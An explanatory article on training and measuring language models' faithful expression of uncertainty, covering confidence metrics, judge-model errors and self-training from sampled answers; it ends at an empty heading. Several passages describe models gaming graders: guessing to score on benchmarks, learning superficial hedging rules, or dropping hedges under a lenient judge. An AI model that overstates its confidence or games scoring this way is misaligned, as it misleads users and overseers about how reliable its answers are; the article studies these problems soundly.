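# Training Language Models to Describe Their Own Uncertainty Faithfully

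## What it means for a model to describe its uncertainty

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. A model can also describe its uncertainty about its own answers, by writing that it is 60% sure, that a date is probably right, or that it lacks some fact. Models write such descriptions easily, but making them accurate is harder and takes training.

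Suppose a user gives a model the same geometry problem ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The problem asks for the area of triangle ABC, which has a right angle at B and a side BC of length 8. The solver has to work out AB from the rest of the figure. The model answers 24 six times, 30 three times and 12 once. These answers and their frequencies give an estimate of the model's answer distribution for the question. The model's intrinsic confidence in a statement is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it, so its intrinsic confidence in "the area is 24" is 0.6.

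The count compares the meaning of answers, not their wording. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of when Barack Obama was born: "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" all agree. Token probabilities alone would miss this agreement. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence, pointed out in 2022 that when a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability even if the model always makes the same claim.

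### Four forms of description

The model in the example could attach a number to its answer, as in "The area is 24 (confidence 0.60)." *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a score from 0.00 to 1.00 for each sentence, where 0.40 to 0.60 means moderate confidence and 0.95 or higher means near-certainty. The prompt also states that the model has "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence. Stating this doesn't give the model that access, and much of the research is about whether training can make the claim even roughly true.

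A model could express uncertainty with a hedge, such as "The area is probably 24." Researchers measure how confident a statement sounds by its decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the statement based only on its wording. In practice, a second language model usually estimates this probability in place of a reader.

A summary of the possible answers, such as "I mostly get 24, sometimes 30, and now and then 12," gives more information than a single probability. Two models could both accurately report 0.6 for their leading answer even if one has a single serious alternative and the other's remaining answers are spread over dozens of values. The summary distinguishes these cases, and a user who learns that 30 is the main alternative can check it.

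In the last form, the model says what it doesn't know, such as "I don't know how to find side AB." In the example, all ten attempts calculate the area as half of 8 times AB, but they get 24, 30 or 12 because they take AB as 6, 7.5 or 3. Anyone can test such a statement by supplying AB and seeing whether the answers improve. Yona and colleagues argue that good hedging needs to give some source for the uncertainty, because a model may be unsure about an ambiguous question, a missing fact or an unclear rule for how it should behave, and a single score doesn't distinguish these. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant by X" can clarify the question, while one who reads "I do not recall X" can look X up.

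### True to the world, or true to the model

One can compare a model's description of its uncertainty with its accuracy or with its own answer distribution. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A description is faithful if it agrees with the model's answer distribution. The two comparisons often lead to the same conclusion. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A statement of very low confidence would have matched both the model's accuracy and its answer distribution.

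A model can describe its uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong if it makes a consistent error, a wrong answer that it gives nearly every time. Suppose the model misreads the figure the same way on every attempt, takes AB as 7.5, and answers 30 ten times out of ten when the area is 24. Writing "The area is 30" without a hedge is then perfectly faithful.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so its conflict with faithfulness is easiest to see in a group. If, for each of 1,000 questions, a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, and 800 of those answers are right, a faithful model states close to full confidence on all 1,000, while a calibrated one states 80%. The mismatch can also go the other way. If answers that appear in six samples out of ten are right 85% of the time, a faithful confidence of 60% is too low to be calibrated.

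Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct count is 1. A faithful summary of those answers would convey real doubt and still omit the correct one.

Lin and colleagues note that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Its stated confidence would then reveal nothing about its internal state, despite being calibrated.

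### The training methods

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, adjusting its parameters until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model. Researchers working on uncertainty then use four further methods, often together.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the responses they want, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. An example meant to teach a model to describe its uncertainty might pair a question with a suitably hedged answer, but the right hedge depends on what that model knows. If the example's answer is "I don't know" and the model does know the fact, training on it teaches the model to express doubt it doesn't have. The dataset stays fixed while the model's knowledge changes, a problem Yona and colleagues call a bootstrapping paradox.

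In preference training, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the annotators' comparisons, without a reward model. With either method, the model learns to write what annotators prefer, including the tone they prefer.

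Reinforcement learning more generally needs only a score for each response, so nobody has to write the ideal one. The model writes a response, a program or another model grades it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For confidence statements, the score could compare the stated number with whether the answer was correct, or with how many of the model's other samples agreed with that answer. The scoring code therefore determines which of the two targets the model is trained toward.

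Self-training uses the model's own outputs as training examples. Developers sample many responses, usually keep those that pass some filter, and fine-tune the same model on them. This suits uncertainty well because a faithful description has to match the answers the model gives when asked repeatedly. Developers can repeat the procedure on the new model, but each round changes the model's behaviour, so the earlier examples may no longer match it.

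### Why models describe themselves badly without such training

A base model imitates human text, which expresses the confidence of the people who wrote it. Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 did better than most humans on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied human confidence, it would have been underconfident on the quiz and overconfident on the arithmetic. The internet text that base models learn from also expresses little doubt, since it is written in what Yona and colleagues call an authoritative voice, and the models rarely express doubt unprompted.

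The training that follows adds an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty correctly. Most current benchmarks use this marking scheme. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and guessing would be better only when *p* exceeded one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main existing benchmarks score answers. They doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination (plausible falsehoods) would outweigh all the others.

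This explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges, because a grader who checks only the final answer gives "probably 24" the same mark as "24". The pressure against hedges comes more from preference training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this bias. Yona and colleagues say there is growing evidence that base models have a well-calibrated internal signal of uncertainty and that later training degrades it. They put the leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of faithfulness where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its intrinsic confidence.

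### The argument for faithful uncertainty as a separate goal

Teaching models more facts is a limited fix for all this. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's expected error rate is at least the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

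In May 2026, Yona and colleagues at Google Research and Tel Aviv University argued that most progress on factual questions has come from putting more facts into models, and little from making models better at distinguishing facts they have learned from those they haven't. They conjectured that this second kind of improvement is inherently hard. It requires discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, which calibration does not provide. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

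The AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Most of the published values that Yona and colleagues collect for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only from about 0.95, which no method they know of reaches on such questions. The data are synthetic, built to resemble published confidence profiles, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off and do not measure any product.

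They propose letting the model answer and hedge. They redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning becomes a hypothesis for the user to consider. If the model has a batch of answers at 60% confidence, it no longer has to withhold the correct majority to avoid giving the wrong ones. The new target also looks reachable because it concerns the model's own behavior. "I am confident" now means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which it can in principle convey without knowing whether the answer is true.

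Part of this is a change of vocabulary, since a user who receives a hedged error still has a wrong answer, though a better idea of what to do with it. The feasibility argument is also incomplete. Anyone can estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by sampling it repeatedly, so the target exists and can be checked, but it doesn't follow that a model can report that confidence in a single answer. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a rule such as "hedge when the question names something rare" and never use its internal state.

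A more serious objection is that an honest report of a false belief still misleads. People who read "I am confident" want to know whether the answer is true and care little whether the model would give it again. In the triangle example, they would come away believing the wrong answer, 30. Yona and colleagues concede this. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and still count them as hallucinations. To address them, they want efforts to teach models more to continue alongside work on faithful uncertainty.

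How much the concession matters depends on how often consistency fails to match correctness. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), whom Yona and colleagues cite, used the spread in meaning among sampled answers to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. This means that if one right and one wrong answer are chosen at random, the wrong one will have the more consistent samples about one time in five. Faithful reports of uncertainty therefore carry a fair amount of information about correctness, but they don't warn the user when the model is consistently wrong.

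Some researchers object that models already encode the truth internally and that better probes will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such encoding covers the full range of obscure facts. Others object that users like decisive answers. The reply is that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without hedging the rest of its answer.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. By default, models were to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to give percentages only when asked. The Spec also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. This ranking is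 about accuracy, and it is stricter than Yona and colleagues because it places a hedged wrong answer below no answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, the second of which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, and is not evidence that they behave that way.

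Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. As part of honesty, Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, to acknowledge when it doesn't know, and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". The first requirement is about how Claude's confidence compares with the world, and the last is about how the confidence Claude conveys compares with the confidence it has. Claude could therefore meet the last requirement but fail the first if it consistently made the same error and accurately conveyed its confidence in the wrong answer.

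## Measuring whether a description matches the model's behaviour

Developers have to choose how to score a description of uncertainty before training starts, because training will push the model toward whatever scores well. The choice depends on the form of the description. Developers can score a stated percentage directly, but they have to convert a hedge into a number first. They have to compare a summary of several possible answers with the model's whole answer distribution. They can check a statement about missing knowledge with the resolution test, in which they give the model the missing information and measure whether its answers improve.

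### Scoring one hedge

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed the faithfulness score that most work on hedges now uses. The score is 1 − |D − C|, where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is the model's intrinsic confidence in the statement. It equals 1 when the wording matches the confidence, and a gap of a given size lowers it equally whether the model hedges too much or too little. When a response makes several claims, the score uses the average gap between D and C.

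Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model outputs 1912 in seven of ten samples and 1915 in the other three. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.7 for 1912 and 0.3 for 1915.

| Response | D | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1912" | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "It was likely 1912" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| "It was 1915" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the bridge really opened in 1915, all three scores stay the same, because neither D nor C depends on the true date. The unhedged answer "It was 1915" would be correct but still score 0.30, because the model usually gives a different answer. An answer can also score a perfect 1.00 without including the date the model gives most often. "It might have been 1915" would do so if its wording made D 0.3.

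In the 2024 experiments, a judge model, Gemini Ultra, extracted the claim from each response, rated its decisiveness, and decided which of 20 further samples contradicted it. On 100 examples, confidence values based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.97 with values based on the researchers' own labels. Twenty samples still leave some noise in the estimate of C. If the model's true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.10, so a perfectly worded hedge would score only about 0.92 on average.

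Rating decisiveness has proved harder. Researchers check the judge's ratings against a public survey in which people assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) retested the 2024 set-up and found a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey's averages, compared with 0.67 for its own prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.88 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small differences between faithfulness scores from different years mean little, because the judges rated the same wording differently.

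### Scoring a model over many questions

A plain average of these scores is a poor way to compare models. If a model never hedges, D is always 1, so its average score equals its average intrinsic confidence. Such a model would look faithful if it nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, averaged the score within each bin, and averaged the ten results. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. Each bin counts equally, however many answers it contains. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall.

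The 0.5 baseline for cMFG is meant to represent wording that ignores the model's confidence, but other uninformative strategies score higher. A model that words every answer at a decisiveness of 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75. One that picks its decisiveness uniformly at random scores about 0.67. A model that has only learned to hedge more can therefore reach a cMFG of 0.7, even if its hedges are unrelated to its confidence. Anyone who trains against cMFG should also check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

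Where C is near 0.5, even the worst possible wording scores close to 0.5, and if every bin contains answers, the overall score cannot fall below 0.2. Some published scores are lower, such as the 0.00 that Liu and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one of their datasets. Empty bins are the likely cause. As Gani and colleagues explain, a model's confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves many of the fixed bins empty or nearly empty, and the score then depends on how the code handles them.

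Gani and colleagues use a revised cMFG, as does *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Each bin holds the same number of answers, and bins that cover a wider range of confidence get more weight. This avoids empty bins but removes the fixed baseline. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average decisiveness of 0.97 and an average confidence of 0.94 by one estimate, and its revised cMFG was 0.91. Its wording matched its confidence, but the model was hardly ever unsure, so the score is little evidence of what it would write if it were.

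### Scoring a number

When a model states its confidence as a number, that number replaces D, and nobody has to interpret the wording. In the bridge example, "1912 (confidence 0.60)" scores 0.90 for faithfulness. Most research on stated confidence instead compares it with whether the answer is correct, using three measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, usually in steps of 0.1. It is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and higher is better.

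The table shows three models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on correct answers, 0.8 on wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 on correct answers, 0.1 on wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The first model is calibrated but has no discrimination, which ECE doesn't measure. ECE can also be low when individual confidences within a group are wrong, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. The second model has a perfect AUROC although it is 80% sure of every wrong answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged. The Brier score penalises both faults, but it is almost the same for the first two models, so it doesn't show which fault a model has.

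In 2026, Yona and colleagues recommended that researchers decide when a model should withhold an answer by plotting how many correct answers it keeps at each error rate, instead of relying on ECE or AUROC.

None of the three can replace a measure of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues computed cMFG for 16 models on ten datasets, along with a Brier score that compared each model's intrinsic confidence with its accuracy. For every model, the two scores were positively correlated across datasets, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.66. A lower Brier score is better, so wording tended to be *less* faithful on the datasets where the model's confidence better predicted whether it was right. Empty bins may explain some of this. On an easy dataset, a model is nearly always confident and right, which gives a good Brier score and leaves the lower bins of cMFG empty.

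### Scoring a summary

A summary such as "probably 1912, possibly 1915" describes several answers and their relative weights, so a single D and a single C cannot represent it. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) at Apple built a measure for such summaries. It is based on the idea that a good summary should be as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large set of its previous answers. In information-theoretic terms, if A is the set of sampled answers, S the summary and B a further answer, S is ideal when it carries exactly as much information about B as A does. They prove that, under mild conditions, this amounts to the simpler requirement that S and A lead to the same prediction for any word hidden in B.

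The SelfReflect metric tests that requirement as follows.

1. Sample 50 answers to the question from the model and keep them as a reference.
2. Sample one more answer and hide one of its words.
3. Show a judge model the question, the summary and the incomplete answer, and record the probability it gives to each word that could fill the gap.
4. Repeat step 3 with the 50 reference answers in place of the summary.
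5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The distance between the two predictions is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability that would have to move between words to turn one into the other. In one example, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was, and the hidden word follows "Edmund". Given the summary, the judge assigns 0.70 to "Barton" and 0.28 to "Deakin". Given the samples, it assigns 0.78 and 0.18, so about a tenth of the probability would have to move. The summary names the right candidates but makes Deakin a little too likely.

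The full procedure repeats this for every word except common function words, in 50 further answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. The final score is the average, and lower is better. Judge models tend to put nearly all their probability on one word even when a synonym would fit, so Kirchhof and colleagues flatten the predictions before comparing them. A full evaluation takes 67 minutes on eight A100 processors. A coarser version, for quick experiments or as a training reward, takes less than a minute.

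To validate the SelfReflect metric, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good summaries of answer distributions and then damaged versions of them. SelfReflect rated the good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8% of pairs. This test is easy, and several simpler methods also scored above 90%. A harder test compared good summaries with almost-good ones that were accurate but left out some possibilities or details. SelfReflect rated the good summary higher in 93.2% of these pairs. A judge model that rated each summary directly, the usual method in earlier work, did so in 47.3%, no better than chance.

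Human raters saw a trivia question, ten sampled answers and two summaries, and chose the summary that better described the samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the metric's agreement with the majority of five raters was 0.69, compared with 0.52 for the direct judge. Individual raters agreed with one another at 0.72.

SelfReflect is less reliable for a single summary than for an average over many. On multiple-choice questions, where one can calculate the true distance exactly, its rank correlation with that distance was 0.65 question by question, compared with 0.76 for the direct judge. Averaged over the whole dataset, both ranked the types of summary perfectly. Anyone who used SelfReflect to reward individual responses in training would be relying on the noisier single-summary scores.

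Another weakness is that the score doesn't penalise length. A "summary" that lists all 50 sampled answers would probably get an excellent score, although no user would want to read it. Kirchhof and colleagues advise reporting the length of summaries next to the score. The score also has no natural scale, so it is only meaningful when compared with a baseline, such as the model's plain answer.

### How models hedge without training

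When Yona and colleagues tested 2024 Gemini and GPT models with an ordinary question prompt, every cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. None of the models hedged, even on questions where their answers varied considerably. Asking for hedges raised the highest cMFG to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure entities, but the correlation between decisiveness and confidence stayed weak.

Liu and colleagues found much the same on a larger scale. Without instructions about uncertainty, their 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets. Choosing the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Only two of the 16 models showed a statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets.

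They then developed MetaFaith, a way of writing better instructions. A strong model writes a system prompt that describes the model under test as highly aware of its own confidence and includes examples of hedging phrases. These prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a basic request to hedge. On questions about obscure entities, GPT-4o-Mini's score rose from 0.57 with the basic request to 0.75 with MetaFaith.

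It is unclear how much of this gain comes from self-knowledge. When Liu and colleagues removed the references to self-awareness and kept the hedging examples, GPT-4o-Mini still reached a cMFG of about 0.69. In the four models they tested this way, the examples alone produced between half and three quarters of the improvement. A model that has seen many hedging phrases will hedge more, and more hedging by itself raises cMFG, up to the 0.75 that a model would score by always hedging moderately.

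In the same study, Liu and colleagues measured how three methods that calibrate confidence against accuracy affect cMFG, using four models and four datasets. The result bears directly on the choice of training target.

- Temperature scaling adjusts how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on its favourite options. It raised cMFG in eight of the 16 cases, left it unchanged in three, and lowered it in five, never by more than 0.04.
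- Fact-and-Reflection is a prompt that has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. Scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29.
- SAR estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the meaning. Scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17.

Liu and colleagues conclude that calibrating against accuracy can harm faithfulness. This is plausible, because a method that moves confidence toward accuracy doesn't necessarily keep it in line with the model's consistency. But the size of the harm is doubtful, because every SAR score is below 0.2, which is impossible unless some bins were empty. SAR is also a way of estimating confidence, so its low scores may reflect the scale of its estimates more than the models' wording. The mild results for temperature scaling are probably a better guide to what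 a trainer should expect.

Newer models do somewhat better. In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reported revised cMFG scores, averaged over ten datasets, of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5, all with MetaFaith prompts. Each model would have scored higher by always using the same hedge, set at the middle of its confidence range. The paper also lists 0.60 for an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's figures on all ten datasets are identical to those Liu and colleagues had published for it under the original cMFG, using the best instruction for each dataset. Comparing them with revised scores to measure the benefit of training would mix two different measures.

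Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which gives them more room to express doubt. This chain also makes intrinsic confidence harder to define, because two attempts at one problem may share no steps. Gani and colleagues compared three estimates of C. One uses the model's internal activations, and another uses its token probabilities. For the third, they stopped the model before a given step, had it continue ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

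The estimates give different results. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.78 with token probabilities and 0.66 with resampled steps on the same text. Over whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the resampled one. A model trained to be faithful under one estimate could easily look unfaithful under another, so anyone who reports a score has to say which estimate they used.

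Reasoning training did not make the models' wording more faithful. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote more text that sounded like hesitation and second thoughts. On graduate-level science questions, its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence, estimated from activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89, and its revised cMFG dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. MetaFaith prompts changed the reasoning models' average score by about zero.

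### How models summarise without training

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on questions from three factual datasets. They scored each model's plain answer, a summary of the possible answers written on request, and a summary written after reasoning about the possibilities. They also sampled each model 10 or 20 times, put the answers back into its prompt, and had it summarise them. The table gives some of the SelfReflect scores, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

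| Model | Plain answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | not tested | 105 | 90 |

When summarising unaided, a few of the smaller models scored a point or two higher than their plain answer. The larger ones scored lower, and reasoning usually lowered scores further. The plain answer is a strong baseline. For half of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time, so the plain answer was already the best possible summary.

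To see what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries mentioned several answers when its samples did. The summaries listed several possibilities 85% of the time when the samples disagreed, but also 67% of the time when they all agreed. The model had learned the format of a summary but was listing answers it would hardly ever give.

Summarising real samples worked for nearly every model. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 this way, while people who summarised the same kind of samples scored 90. So the model can describe its answer distribution well enough when it is given sampled answers, but not without them. Generating 20 samples and a summary took 4.5 seconds, against 1.6 for a plain answer, and training is an attempt to get the same description in a single response. Kirchhof and colleagues tried fine-tuning a model on such summaries,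 but it didn't work on new questions.

### When the judge is wrong

Nearly all of these measures depend on a program that reads and judges text. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC require each answer to be marked correct or incorrect, and people rarely do this when there are thousands of answers. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. Of these, 61 used automated judges to decide correctness, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human labels.

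To see how much this matters, Ilia and Aziz had people label the answers of four small models to 300 questions. They ranked seven measures of uncertainty by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using each of a range of automated judges, from simple text matching to language models. They graded the judges by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge accepts most of the correct answers and few wrong ones.

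Poor judges lowered the scores of the best uncertainty measures most. When Qwen2.5 7B answered trivia questions and humans labelled the answers, intrinsic confidence had the highest AUROC, at 0.82. Predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the model's answers are without grouping them by meaning, had the lowest, at 0.67. With judges whose F1 was below 0.3, intrinsic confidence fell to an average of 0.71 and predictive entropy rose to 0.96, so a researcher who relied on those judges would have chosen the worst measure over the best.

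Judge errors lower the AUROC of good measures more because good measures rank correct answers near the top. If the judge marks one of those answers wrong, it counts as an error that the model was very sure of. A poor measure scatters correct answers throughout the ranking, so the same mistake lowers its AUROC less. Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best measure was the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. Judges with an F1 above 0.7 still lowered this by 0.11 on average.

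F1 is also only a rough guide to which judge to use, since judges with nearly the same F1 can rank the measures of uncertainty quite differently. The ranking depends on whether the judge's mistakes fall on answers with high or low confidence. Ilia and Aziz advise labelling a small sample by hand and checking that the judge's labels produce the same ranking as the human labels. In their experiments, about 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

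Measuring faithfulness doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, but it does require a judge to decide which samples contradict a claim. If the judge in the bridge example overlooks one of the three answers that say 1915, C rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The score for "It was likely 1912" then falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and the score for the flat "It was 1912" rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If the judge overlooks two, the flat answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.75, so training against such a lenient judge would teach the model to stop hedging.

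## Writing training examples from the model's own repeated answers

Developers can use repeated sampling to write training examples as well as to score descriptions. They sample several answers to each question, group them by meaning, and work out the model's confidence in each one. Then they attach a statement of matching confidence to the answer and fine-tune the model on the result. Some versions don't need the correct answers.

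### Labels from whole types of question

The earliest work of this kind took its confidence labels from a model's accuracy on similar questions. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced CalibratedMath, a test suite of 21 arithmetic tasks such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, divided into sub-tasks by digit count and number format. For each sub-task in the addition and subtraction group, GPT-3 answered 100 questions with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Its accuracy on those questions became the confidence label for all of them, so if it got 44 right, all 100 training examples ended with "Confidence: 44%".

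The training set had about 10,000 examples. Each contained a question and GPT-3's earlier answer, and the model was trained to produce only the confidence, so the answers stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for stating the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than constant confidence, and both scored about 0.15. The fine-tuned model also seemed to use only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

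Confidence labels based on a model's average accuracy on a type of question are coarse. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. These labels also don't show whether the model would give the same answer again, which faithfulness requires. Sampling the same question repeatedly solves both problems, since each answer can then be labeled by how often the model repeats it.

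### From ten samples to a training example

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It has five steps and needs a list of questions but not their correct answers.

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Split the response into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in each claim from its other sampled responses.
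4. Add a hedge to each claim that matches the confidence.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new response.

Eikema and colleagues did this for ten samples per question and reused them for the comparisons in step 3. They skipped step 2 because at least 98% of the answers made a single claim.

Step 3 compares each answer only with the other nine. An answer never contradicts itself, so including it would make its confidence too high. If the model gives an answer a fraction *p* of the time, including it would raise its average confidence from *p* to 0.1 + 0.9*p*, and even an answer the model almost never gives would get at least 0.1.

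The hedges come from a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. The last column below shows how many of the ten samples must agree for an answer to get each hedge, assuming the answers fall into clearly separate groups.

| Confidence | Hedge | Samples with this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible | 2 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely | 3 |
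| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful | 4 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible | 5 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely | 6 or 7 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely | 8 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely | 9 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | certain | 10 |

Suppose the model dates a bridge to 1912 in seven of ten samples and to 1915 in the other three. Each 1912 answer agrees with six of the other nine samples, which gives it a confidence of 0.67, while each 1915 answer agrees with only two, for a confidence of 0.22. Eikema and colleagues tried adding the hedge in two ways, by having a second language model work it into the sentence and by appending it with a template.

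| Sampled answer | Copies | Woven in | Appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1912. | 7 | It is likely that the bridge opened in 1912. | The bridge opened in 1912. It is likely. |
| The bridge opened in 1915. | 3 | It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1915. | The bridge opened in 1915. It is unlikely. |

Each training example pairs the question with one hedged answer. The question produces ten examples, seven with the answer 1912 and three with 1915, regardless of which date is correct.

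The hedges at the bottom of the scale can mislead readers. The scale assigns "impossible" to an answer that appears once in ten samples, even though the model has just given that answer. When asked about the film *Two of Us*, one trained model wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed it. A reader would take this as evidence against Elsley, but it only means that the model has no settled answer. "This is a guess" would be more accurate.

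### Why the answers should stay the same

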